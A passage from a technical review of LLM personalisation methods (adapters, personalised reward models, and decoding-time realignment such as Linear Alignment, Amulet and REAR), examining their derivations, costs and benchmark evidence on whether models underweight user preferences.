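where P(A) is the probability that the ideal trained model would give those responses. In the earlier example with β = 1, the ideal model gives the collaborative plan 40%. If the plan never appears among the samples, the loss is about half a point, on a scale where that plan scores one point more than the gamified one. Training for longer on the same samples doesn't reduce it.

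Even reinforcement learning that samples continually may add less than its scores suggest. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. On a task about counting legs, the trained model ProRL was right 28% of the time with one attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. But with 1,024 attempts per question, the starting model solved 40% of the questions and ProRL only 30%. Training had made correct answers easier to get, but ProRL no longer solved some questions that the starting model could. On some tasks, training did extend the range of questions a model could solve, but across all tasks, each model lost more solvable questions than it gained.

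This kind of fine-tuning therefore resembles realignment, because both mostly make existing answers more likely. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation from another model can also add new knowledge. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites several studies in which adding knowledge this way before reinforcement learning typically worked better than reinforcement learning alone. If the student wants exercises in a notation that is new to the model, somebody has to provide examples, either in training or in the prompt.

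### Prompting, realignment and per-user fine-tuning

To tailor a model's answers to one person, a developer can describe that person in the prompt, change the strength of a signal, or train part of the model on that person's history.

| | Prompting | Realignment | Per-user fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data about the user | A sentence or a few examples | None for overall strength; a stated preference for one user's weight | A history of choices or writing |
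| Cost per user | Storing text | Storing λ | Training and storing parameters |
| Cost per answer | A longer prompt | About twice the computation, unless distilled | Close to that of the original model |
| How to undo it | Delete the text | Set λ back to 1 | Remove the added parameters, or restore the old ones |
| Main side effect | Using the preference where it is irrelevant | Amplifying whatever else the signal contains | Changing unrelated behaviour |
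| Adding what the model lacks | Anything the prompt can explain | No | Yes, with suitable data |

The main obstacle to per-user training is a lack of data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers, which after filtering had 1,287 users with an average of six conversations each. A second dataset, of Reddit summaries, has about 3,750 judgements per person but only 40 people. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), personalisation through training also takes much more computation than prompting and risks overfitting, where a model learns incidental details of a user's history along with their tastes.

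Researchers usually reduce the computing resources fine-tuning needs with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains an adapter, a set of small matrices that modify the model's calculations. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compared private adapters, retrieval from the user's history, and their own method, LINEUP, which learns a shared set of adapter components from other users. LINEUP picks and weights components to suit the user's history and the current question, then fits eight numbers to the individual. All the methods below used a Llama-2-7B model already trained on the task.

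| Method | Movie tagging, accuracy | News categories, accuracy | Product ratings, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.221 |
| Retrieval in the prompt | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.216 |
| Private adapter | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.181 |
| LINEUP | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.152 |

Private adapters beat retrieval on two of these tasks and lost on the third. Each user's adapter had 4.19 million parameters, so adapters for 1,024 users would take up 8.60 GB, compared with 151 MB for LINEUP, including its shared components. When each user had only one past record, a private adapter reached 79.3% on news categories, one point above no personalisation, and LINEUP reached 80.6%.

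LINEUP works because much of each user's adapter is shared with other users' adapters. Sui and colleagues found 32 directions of change in one group of users' adapters that accounted for 54–68% of the size of the changes in other people's, compared with under 1% for random directions. This resembles the realignment view, since adapting to a new person mostly means weighting existing components, although those components first had to be learned from other users on the same task.

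The same experiments are evidence against giving each user one fixed strength. For a given user, the directions that helped varied a great deal from one question to the next. This question-to-question variation made up 83% of the variation in movie tagging and 61% in news categories, after the researchers adjusted for differences in overall sensitivity. For example, a student's dislike of games matters a lot for a study plan but not at all for checking a proof.

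Training even a small adapter takes too much memory on a phone. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a network that reads examples of a user's writing once and produces an adapter for that user. The phone can then leave the examples out of the prompt, which makes each answer faster. With two small Gemma models and three writing tasks, the generated adapters matched or beat both individually trained adapters and examples in the prompt, measured by word overlap with what the user had written. On product reviews and Reddit posts, they improved on an unpersonalised adapter for more than three-quarters of users in almost every configuration.

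Augenstein and colleagues expect the method to work poorly for unusual users, because it depends on the new user resembling people in the training data. They think only real fine-tuning is likely to bring a large improvement for someone with very unusual tastes.

### Personalised reward models

Another option is to personalise the reward model and use its scores to train the language model or choose among its answers. The simplest way is to put a user's past choices in the reward model's prompt, each with a chosen and a rejected response. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models take into account which response the user chose. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels so that the prompt described a user with the opposite tastes. On average, 85.95% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap stayed the same.

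The models did use the examples, since including them raised a Qwen-based model's accuracy on one training set from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which topics the user had asked about. Giving the user's history more weight in realignment would then amplify those shortcuts too. The student's plain statement is a different kind of evidence, but a record of rejected quiz apps might have this problem.

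Realignment updates part of the reward model while it processes the user's past choices. For each choice, it changes one matrix so that responses resembling the chosen one score higher and responses resembling the rejected one score lower. Swapping which response is labeled as chosen reverses the update. The method takes a single pass through the model and improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best alternatives.

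*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, by Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), comes closer to realignment. Its method computes the differences between the model's internal representations of preferred and rejected responses in a large pooled dataset, then finds the main directions of those differences. Each direction serves as a separate reward. For a new user, the method gives more weight to the directions that best predict a small set of their choices, without training the model further.

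With a Gemma-based model, an ordinary single reward identified the funnier response 69% of the time, while the best of 100 directions did so 96% of the time. Luo and colleagues picked that direction by its test score, so the 96% reflects what the representations contain more than the accuracy a new user would get. Still, it suggests that pooled training can leave usable information about individual tastes in a model even when its single score averages them out. Choosing a different direction would not help with a taste that the representations don't capture.

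Other recent results are weaker. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of good answers that differ mainly in whether they meet one user's needs. Gemini 3 Flash did best, scoring 72–76% across three subject areas without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what individual users want and what people want in general. Five reward models fine-tuned for personalisation scored only 49–68%. However, the benchmark has just one question per user, which disadvantages methods that learn from several of a person's choices.

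### Side effects on other behaviour

Fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to its purpose. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four instruction-tuned models on mathematics and programming, then tested them on 15 other qualities, including refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, up or down, and reinforcement learning by 1.53. Improvements and declines were about equally common. One of the more worrying declines for a personal assistant was in following explicit instructions, where Qwen2.5-3B's score fell by almost 12 points after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics.

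Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning reduced the drift. In two of the models, the average shift fell from 4.68 points without a penalty to 2.29 with the strongest penalty, though the penalty also undid some improvements. These experiments retrained all of a model's parameters on a new task. A small adapter for one user's taste might do less damage, but Elcock and colleagues did not test that.

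Fine-tuning can also make a model depend on information that is missing later. *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict how residents would respond to local issues. The best version beat every equally cheap prompting method. But a model trained with one kind of background material and tested with another did 3.5 points worse than the original model.

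Realignment also has side effects. When Zhu and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 2 in the version of Qwen2.5-7B with the added layer, its score on a truthfulness test rose from 56.4 to 61.1, but its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 82.2% to 65.5%. Its score on the second question in a conversation also fell, from 7.01 to 5.58 out of 10. In one example, a model solved a puzzle about parked cars, but when asked to list the car colours from last to first, it gave a general list of popular car colours.

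Zhu and colleagues blame the preference data, which contained only single questions and answers, so that a higher λ also strengthened the habit of treating each question on its own. That habit would badly serve a student who mentions disliking games early in a conversation. Because λ is adjustable, the researchers could lower it for the second question alone, and scores then stayed between about 7.2 and 7.7. Developers can't adjust a fine-tuned model this way unless they keep the original model or a removable adapter to mix it with.

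## How can a user's preference be given more weight during generation?

A developer can amplify a stated preference by running the same model on the same question twice, once with the preference in the prompt and once without it, and magnifying the difference between the results. Let q be the student's question about enjoyable ways to study maths, and p the remark about disliking games. The adjusted probability of a response y is

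π_λ(y | q, p) ∝ π(y | q)^(1−λ) × π(y | q, p)^λ.

This is the formula that decoding-time realignment uses to mix two models, applied to two prompts. The model without the remark takes the place of the reference model, and the same model with the remark takes the place of the aligned one. As before, λ = 1 changes nothing and a higher value amplifies the remark. In logarithms, apart from a constant,

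log π_λ(y | q, p) = log π(y | q) + λ × [log π(y | q, p) − log π(y | q)].

The part in brackets is the log-ratio, and λ multiplies nothing else, so any general fondness for games keeps its original weight.

The log-ratio measures the effect of whatever text the developer removes. If the student's message also mentioned an exam on Friday and the developer removed the whole message, λ would amplify the urgency of the exam along with the dislike of games. The developer also has to know which text contains the preference.

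Linear Alignment and Amulet use this difference to change each token's probability as the model writes. REAR uses it to score answers, or parts of answers, that the model has already written.

### Linear Alignment

*Linear Alignment* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) introduces its method with the example of a request for well-known mathematicians, accompanied by a note that the user is a child. The note alone hardly changes the answer, which remains a dry list beginning with Euclid and Archimedes. When the method amplifies the note's effect, the model presents Euclid as a kind of detective who showed that maths problems are true.

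Gao and colleagues derive the method from the problem that RLHF tries to solve, taken one token at a time. Let μ₀ be the model's logits for the next token. Some unknown function Q says how good any other set of logits μ would be for this user. Close to μ₀, a straight-line approximation is enough:

Q(μ) ≈ Q(μ₀) + (μ − μ₀) · g,

where g is the gradient, the direction in which Q rises fastest. As in RLHF, the new logits must stay close to the old ones. If closeness means ordinary straight-line distance, the best choice is a single step along the gradient:

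μ = μ₀ + k × g/‖g‖.

The limit on distance determines the step length k, but Gao and colleagues find k hard to calculate, so they treat it as a setting to tune.

They still need the gradient g, and they have no reward model to supply it. Instead, they rate each token by its probability when the prompt states the user's preference, minus its average probability over all the preferences users might have. They treat the model's output without a stated preference as that average, which fits the picture of a language model as a mixture of many writers. The gradient is then the output with the preference minus the output without it.

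Starting from the logits without the preference and adding k times the unscaled difference in logits gives exactly the mixture with λ = k. The published algorithm first scales the difference to a length of one, so the logits move the same distance at every token, even where the dislike of games hardly matters. The plain mixture moves them further where the dislike matters more.

### Amulet

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, argue that one step is too crude an approximation of what a user wants. Their method adjusts the probabilities repeatedly, by default over 60 rounds for every token. In round t, each candidate token a has the utility

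u_t(a) = c × [log π_t(a) − log π_base(a)].

Here π_base is the model's distribution for the question alone, and π_t is the current adjusted distribution, starting with π₁, the model's ordinary distribution with the preference in the prompt. A token has a high utility if the preference has made it more likely. Suppose the remark about games raises the probability of "friend" from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers that of "game" from 0.6 to 0.4. In the first round, "friend" has a utility of 0.41c and "game" −0.41c.

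Chasing utility alone would push all the probability onto a few tokens. Amulet therefore values a whole distribution π at

average utility under π − κ × KL(π ‖ π₁),

which penalises it for moving away from the ordinary answer to the full prompt. The next distribution maximises the sum of these values over all rounds so far, minus (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_t). The last term limits how far the distribution can move in a single round, and η is the learning rate. (Amulet's own symbols for c and κ are α and λ, which have other meanings in REAR.)

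Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ exp{[η × (u₁(a) + … + u_t(a)) + κηt × log π₁(a) + log π_t(a)] / (κηt + 1)}.

The method adds the utilities from every round to the weighted log-probabilities from the first and current distributions. It then divides the total by the sum of the two weights and converts the result back into probabilities. After the last round, the model samples a token, adds it to both versions of the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

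Every utility is a multiple of the same log-ratio, apart from a constant, so each round only changes how much of that log-ratio the method adds, and the result is always a mixture of the original two distributions with some strength λ. With the default settings, c = κ = 2 and η = 10, λ starts at 1 and rises to 1.95 after one update, about 4.5 after 20 rounds, 5.6 after 60 and 6.1 after 100. A developer could get the same probabilities as 60 rounds in one step by setting λ to about 5.6 in the mixture formula. In the example, "friend" would rise from 60% to about 98%.

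This pattern fits what Zhang, Bai and colleagues saw when they varied the number of rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first 20, and too many rounds made the answers worse. Their proof that the updates converge requires η × (κ + 1) to be less than 1, but the default settings make it 30. At those settings, the strength keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

Amulet and Linear Alignment both rescale the probabilities at every token, so they are inexact in the same way as mixing two models token by token. Zhang, Bai and colleagues add that Amulet can be used only if the model knows enough to answer the question and putting the preference in the prompt already improves the answer somewhat.

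Both methods also need the preference to be stated in words. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers a related method for users who have not stated one. It describes a user's taste as a combination of predefined attributes, estimates that combination from 50–100 examples, and uses it to steer the model as it writes. It could in principle learn from a long record of the student's choices, but two rejected quiz apps would be too few examples.

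### Deriving the REAR score

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced REAR, reach the same combination of log-probabilities by asking what reward the model already seems to maximise. They treat writing as a series of decisions. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far, the action a is the next token, and the new state s′ is s with that token added. Each token has a reward, and the usual KL penalty applies when the model departs from its reference model.

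For one token, that penalty is β × (log π − log π_ref) on average. Zhang and colleagues move the log π_ref part into the reward, which leaves −β log π as a bonus for keeping the choice of tokens varied. The best possible model for this problem is

π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/β].

Q(s, a) is the reward for the token plus the value of everything expected to follow it. V(s) is the value of the state before the choice, and subtracting it makes the probabilities add up to one. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, as in the REAR experiments, Q(s, a) equals r(s, a) + V(s′). Substituting this and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

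r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

DPO relies on the same kind of rearrangement.

The next step is to apply this result to both prompts. With the question alone, the model maximises a question reward r_q. With the preference added, it maximises a total reward, which Zhang and colleagues split into two parts:

r_total = r_q + α × r_p.

Here r_p is the preference reward and α is its implicit weight. By definition, α × r_p is whatever remains after subtracting r_q from r_total, so the split always exists if the model is optimal for some reward under each prompt. The algebra does not establish whether that assumption is reasonable.

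REAR replaces α with an adjustable coefficient α̂ and defines the realignment strength as λ = α̂/α. Since α × r_p is r_total − r_q, the new reward is

r_q + α̂ × r_p = r_q + λ × (r_total − r_q) = (1 − λ) × r_q + λ × r_total.

The unknown α survives only inside λ. Writing both rewards in terms of probabilities turns this into

β × [(1 − λ) log π(a | s) + λ log π(a | s, p)] + Z(s) − Z(s′),

where Z combines the values of the state under the two prompts in the same proportions, 1 − λ and λ.

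The Z terms look like a serious obstacle, because nobody can compute them. But each state is the end of one step and the beginning of the next. When one adds up the rewards for a whole answer, the sum contains

Z(s₀) − Z(s₁) + Z(s₁) − Z(s₂) + …,

and everything cancels except Z(s₀), since no further reward follows a finished answer. Z(s₀) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer and doesn't affect which one ranks highest. The factor β is positive and common to all of them, so it can go too. This leaves the REAR score:

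S(y) = (1 − λ) log π(y | q) + λ log π(y | q, p).

This is the logarithm of the mixture formula without its constant. A developer can calculate it without knowing the rewards, β or α, but λ has no absolute meaning because it multiplies an unknown weight.

### A worked example

Suppose the model has written three replies to the student. One suggests games, one suggests a study group, and one offers little advice and mostly repeats that the student dislikes games. The log-probabilities in the table are invented.

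| Reply | Without the preference | With the preference | Log-ratio | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | −20 | −22 | −2 | **−22** | −26 | −60 |
| Study group | −26 | −23 | +3 | −23 | **−17** | 34 |
| Repeats the dislike | −39 | −35 | +4 | −35 | −27 | **41** |

For the study group at λ = 3, the score is (−2) × (−26) + 3 × (−23) = −17. Scores can be positive at high strengths because they are no longer log-probabilities, and only their order matters.

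Without the remark, the games reply is e⁶, or about 400, times as probable as the study group reply. With it, the games reply is only 2.7 times as probable. The remark cuts the odds by a factor of about 150, but the games reply was so much more probable to begin with that it is still the more likely one at λ = 1. A small increase in λ, to just above 1.2, makes the study group reply more likely.

It keeps that lead until λ reaches 13. Beyond that point, the repetitive reply wins because it has the highest log-ratio, even though it is a poor answer with or without the remark. Bayes' rule helps to explain why. If the model's probabilities were fully consistent with one another, then

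π(y | q, p) / π(y | q) = P(p | q, y) / P(p | q).

The right-hand side is the factor by which reading the reply raises the probability that this user has this preference. A reply that keeps mentioning the student's dislike of games makes the preference very easy to guess, while a good study plan that leaves out games gives much less evidence of it. At high values of λ, the score therefore favours replies that mention the preference over replies that follow it without mentioning it.

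### Choosing among answers with REAR

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-N sampling. Zhang and colleagues have the model write 16 answers with the preference in the prompt, which also gives each answer's log-probability under that prompt. To get each answer's log-probability without the preference, they run the model once over the question followed by the finished answer. This pass is fast because the model processes all the tokens in parallel instead of writing them one by one. The system then returns the answer with the highest score.

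Best-of-N generates replies with the ordinary model and applies the preference only when choosing among them. The default strength is λ = 20, which would be very high for a method that alters each token. In the example, this strength picks the repetitive reply if it is among the candidates. But the ordinary model is about e¹³, or 440,000, times less likely to write that reply than the games reply, so it would almost never appear among 16 samples, and the study group reply would probably be chosen. This protection fails if the model often writes bad candidates, such as repetitive replies, because a strength of 20 would then pick them out.

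The same limit applies to good answers. If the model suggests a study group in 5% of its answers, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 samples will suggest one. If it does so in only 1%, the chance falls to 15%, and no value of λ can select a plan that is missing from the samples.

Setting λ to 1 in best-of-N also differs slightly from normal generation, because it returns the most probable of the 16 answers rather than a single random draw. This tends to favour short answers, since every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability. At high values of λ, a long answer can score well if it keeps adding tokens that the preference makes more likely.

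Tree search applies the score before the answer is complete. Zhang and colleagues adapt diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which develops several partial answers in parallel and tries to keep them different. Their version starts with four branches and generates four continuations of each, up to the next line break. It uses the REAR scores to decide which continuations to keep, then repeats. For the student, the search could drop a branch as soon as its first line proposed a quiz game, and extend a plan for a study group instead.

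The derivation supports this use less firmly. Unfinished answers end in different states, so their final Z terms differ and don't cancel. The search leaves out these terms, so it may drop a branch that starts weakly but would have led to an excellent answer.

Repeated selection also gives the score more influence over the final text than a single choice does. On a role-playing benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report tree search results for strengths (λ) from 0.3 to 1.5, with the best at λ = 1. Best-of-N did best at λ = 50, the highest they tried. A strength that works for one procedure may not work for another.

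### What the methods cost

Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on a machine with eight graphics processors, using questions from PrefEval. The baseline, greedy decoding, generates one answer by always taking the most probable next token.

| Method | Seconds per answer | Relative to greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.20 | 1 |
| REAR, best of 16 | 2.80 | 14 |
| Best of 16, judged by the same model | 4.00 | 20 |
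| Best of 16, judged by a separate reward model | 4.70 | 23.5 |
| Linear Alignment | 6.19 | 31 |
| REAR, tree search | 9.60 | 48 |
| Amulet | 18.34 | 92 |

REAR's best-of-N uses most of its computation to generate the 16 answers rather than to score them. A developer can reduce the computation by generating fewer answers, at the risk of missing a suitable one.

With 60 rounds of calculation per token, Amulet took more than five times as long as simply adding the preference to the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with its abstract's description of the added time as negligible. Zhang, Bai and colleagues timed Llama-2-7B on a single graphics processor. The model took 21.46 milliseconds per token with the preference in the prompt, 101.69 with Amulet set to one round, and 112.81 with Amulet set to 60. The extra rounds therefore added only about 11 milliseconds. They attribute the slowdown largely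 to software, because ordinary generation used an optimised library and Amulet did not.

Differences in software probably account for much of the 92-fold slowdown as well. Zhang and colleagues ran REAR on vLLM, a fast engine for serving models, but ran Amulet and Linear Alignment on the code that Amulet's developers released. Amulet took about three times as long as Linear Alignment in the REAR tests, but only 11% longer in the tests by Amulet's developers.

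Gao and colleagues obtained a much lower figure for Linear Alignment. It needs about twice the computation of normal generation because the model processes two prompts, but the processor can handle both at once. On Vicuna-7B, generation slowed only from 46 to 42.4 tokens per second. They generated one answer at a time, which usually leaves a graphics processor with spare capacity. A busy service would have less to spare, so the doubled computation would raise its costs more noticeably. Since Amulet's 60 rounds reduce to a single mixture, an efficient version should need about as much computation as Linear Alignment.

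Memory can also be a problem. Zhang and colleagues left Amulet and Linear Alignment out of their tests on long conversations because both methods ran out of memory.

### Access to the model's probabilities

Linear Alignment and Amulet need the model's logits for every token in the vocabulary, under both prompts, at every step. They also have to change the probabilities before the model picks a token. A service that returns only finished text doesn't allow this.

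REAR requires less. It needs the log-probability of each token in an answer, first with the preference in the prompt and then without it. The log-probabilities without the preference are harder to get from a commercial service, because the service has to score existing text instead of writing new text.

Commercial support for log-probabilities is inconsistent. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer shows a working request to GPT-4.1 nano for the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Another developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models return log-probabilities for their visible text when reasoning is off. According to a post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, the expected response from the GPT-5 series with reasoning on is an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's reference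 page *Create chat completion*, support for such settings varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

Whether Google provides log-probabilities also depends on the interface. A developer writes in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that they are available for Gemini through Google's Vertex AI platform but not through the newer Interactions interface. In 2025, Anthropic said the interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude ignores the log-probability setting.

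Even when a service returns log-probabilities for the text it generates, they supply only the first half of the REAR score. A list of the top 20 tokens is not enough for the second half, because a word that the preference made likely may fall outside the top 20 once the preference is removed. For now, these methods are mainly practical with open models.

Reasoning causes a further difficulty, even with an open model. If the model writes "the student dislikes games, so I should avoid them" in its reasoning before it answers, deleting the student's remark from the prompt leaves the preference in the reasoning, so the log-ratio for the answer would be far too small. The developer would also have to remove the reasoning or generate new reasoning without the preference, and either choice changes what the log-ratio measures.

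## Does the evidence show that models underweight preferences?

The derivation of REAR cannot show that a model gives a preference too little weight. Zhang and colleagues define the weighted preference reward as the total reward minus the question reward. This subtraction works for every model, including one that already weights preferences perfectly. It also works if the "preference" isn't a preference at all, such as the name of the student's cat.

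The derivation assumes that the model maximises some reward under each prompt, but this excludes almost no models. Any model that gives every token a positive probability is optimal for at least one reward, namely β times the logarithm of its own probabilities.

No one can measure α either. If the remark about games raises the log-probability of a study-group plan by 3 and β is 1, then α × r_p is 3, apart from terms that are the same for every complete answer. A preference reward of 3 with a weight of 1 and a preference reward of 30 with a weight of 0.1 would therefore describe exactly the same model.

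We need a standard from outside the model to call a weight too low, and the obvious one is the user's judgement. A model underweights a preference if the user would, on average, be happier with its answers at some λ above 1 than at λ = 1, which only experiments can test.

### Amulet's results on style

Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested Amulet with requests about style, such as being creative or concise. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets of 548 to 3,845 questions each. ArmoRM-8B, a reward model, scored how well each answer followed instructions. The table gives average scores for two of the models.

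| Model and preference | No preference | Preference in prompt | Linear Alignment | Amulet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, creative | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, concise | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, verbose | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2-7B, creative | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2-7B, concise | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-7B, verbose | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

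Across all four models and four preferences (the three above and "uplifting"), Amulet scored highest in 75% of the 64 combinations of model, dataset and preference, and Linear Alignment in 20%. With four other preferences (sycophantic, formal, pleasant and complex), Amulet scored highest in 57.8% and Linear Alignment in 32.8%. Amulet also did better when GPT-4o compared pairs of answers. Even for Qwen2-7B, it won at least 62.2% of comparisons on one dataset.

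These results are fairly direct evidence of underweighting, because Amulet and the plain prompt each produce a single answer and differ mainly in strength. The strength is 1 for the plain prompt and about 5.6 for Amulet's default settings. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues varied the number of rounds, most settings did best between 40 and 80, which corresponds to a strength of roughly 5 to 6.

The wording of the preferences makes this finding less general than it looks. In the published examples, the model is prompted to give answers that are concise, verbose or sycophantic "as much as possible". A model can hardly overdo a quality that the user wants in unlimited amounts, so the test favours high strengths. In one verbose example, Llama-3.1-8B with Amulet addressed travellers as "peripatetic individuals" and used the non-existent word "unwavelmable". The student who dislikes games, by contrast,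 wants a good study plan that happens to contain none.

Amulet also scored highest for all four main preferences on the largest model tested, Llama-2-70B. On the smallest, Qwen2-0.5B, stating the preference alone worked better than Amulet for the creative and verbose styles. A very small model may not write well enough in a given style for amplification to help.

### REAR's results on what users want

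The tests of REAR are closer to the student's case because most of them concern the content of an answer. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all three forms of preference in PrefEval, and on Multifaceted Bench and Ping-Pong. Multifaceted Bench gives each question its own scoring guide and description of what the user wants, and Ping-Pong tests role-play over several turns. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, except for PrefEval's choice-based preferences, where the model picked one of four options.

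| Test | Greedy | Linear Alignment | Amulet | Best of 16, self-judged | Best of 16, REAR | Tree search, REAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, explicit | 67.0 | 64.2 | 68.5 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| PrefEval, choice-based | 71.5 | 78.0 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| PrefEval, persona-driven | 12.0 | 12.8 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 75.3 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
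| Ping-Pong | 2.97 | 3.01 | 2.87 | 3.01 | 3.07 | 3.03 |

REAR scored highest on every test, but the size of the gain varied. With tree search, it raised the score for explicit preferences by 10.7 points. The score for persona-driven preferences rose by 7.1 points, but responses still failed to follow them about four times in five. The gain on Multifaceted Bench was only 1.5 points.

The weak results for Amulet and Linear Alignment count against the diagnosis that models underweight preferences. Both methods give the preference more weight at every token, yet Amulet raised the explicit score by 1.5 points and Linear Alignment lowered it by 2.8. If too little weight were the main fault, they should have done better. Their settings may partly explain the results, since Amulet's defaults came from tests of writing style. Both methods also adjust one token at a time, so they may commit to a sentence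 about nightlife in New Orleans before any word connected with jazz appears. Linear Alignment did raise the choice-based score, for which the model only had to choose an option, by 6.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues then inserted unrelated turns between an explicit preference and the question.

| Unrelated turns | Approximate tokens | Greedy | Best of 16, self-judged | Best of 16, REAR | Tree search, REAR |
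|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 13.3 | 16.0 | 29.9 | 33.4 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 20.7 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 16,000 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 7.2 |

After five turns, REAR more than doubled the score. This is the best result for the realignment view, since a model is unlikely to lose track of a plain sentence within 1,000 tokens. But REAR recovered only 20 of the 54 points the model had lost to those five turns. After 100 turns, it added 3 points, and more than nine in ten answers were still unsatisfactory.

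The gains extend beyond Qwen to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With λ still at 20, tree search raised the explicit score from 74.6 to 86.4, the choice-based score from 76.4 to 82.1 and the Multifaceted score from 73.5 to 74.6. Best-of-16 with the same scoring formula raised the explicit score to only 78.4. Tree search may have found better answers than 16 independent attempts did, or it may have helped by applying the score repeatedly during generation.

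Zhang and colleagues also compared REAR with Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B, a separate reward model of similar size. When each picked the best of several answers, REAR did better on three of four tasks. The model's own probabilities are therefore at least as useful a guide to a user's preference as a general reward model's score. This supports the realignment view's claim that a usable signal exists, but its other claim, that ordinary generation gives this signal too little weight, needs separate evidence.

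### The missing run at λ = 1

Unlike greedy decoding, REAR gives the preference more weight and chooses from 16 answers instead of producing one. A run of REAR at λ = 1 would separate the effects of these two differences, because it would choose the most probable of the 16 answers without changing any weight. Zhang and colleagues don't report this run for PrefEval or Multifaceted Bench, where the lowest λ they report is 3.

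| Test and method | λ = 3 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, best of 16 | 71.9 | 72.3 | 74.1 | 71.4 |
| Explicit, tree search | 77.4 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| Choice-based, best of 16 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| Choice-based, tree search | 73.8 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Persona-driven, best of 16 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| Persona-driven, tree search | 14.7 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 18.1 |
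| Multifaceted, best of 16 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 75.3 |
| Multifaceted, tree search | 74.5 | 75.3 | 76.8 | 75.6 |

Tree search at λ = 3 had the highest explicit score, 77.7, although the default elsewhere was λ = 20. The tree-search score fell steadily as λ rose from 3 to 50, so the best strength could be 3, 2 or even 1. With best-of-16, λ = 3 already gave 4.9 of the 7.1 points gained over greedy decoding.

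Favouring a model's more probable answers can improve its output even when no weight changes. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites work in which sampling from a sharpened version of a model, one that favours its likelier answers, matched or outperformed reinforcement learning. REAR's role-play results may be an example. With tree search, the best score was 3.03, at strength λ = 1, compared with 2.97 for greedy decoding. That strength leaves the persona's weight unchanged, so reweighting the persona cannot explain the gain.

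The maths results support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues used a sentence asking for rigour as the preference and added up the scores of all the samples that reached the same final answer. This raised Qwen's accuracy on MATH500 from 74.6% to 82.6%. The exact strength made little difference between 3 and 50, with accuracy staying between 82.2% and 82.6%.

Other parts of the sweep favour a higher weight. As λ rose from 3 to 20, tree search gained 4.8 points on choice-based preferences and 4.4 on persona-driven ones. If the tests used all 1,000 preferences, differences of a point or two could easily be chance, but gains this large are less likely to be. Best-of-16 on role-play also improved at every step, from 2.92 at λ = 3 to 3.07 at λ = 50. A run at λ = 1 might do little better than greedy decoding on PrefEval, since both favour probable text. If so, most of the improvement over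 greedy decoding would come from the extra weight.

Zhang and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that they had picked each strength, λ, because it happened to suit the test questions. When they chose λ again using a separate fifth of the data, they got the same value in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, the new value changed the score by only 0.2 points.

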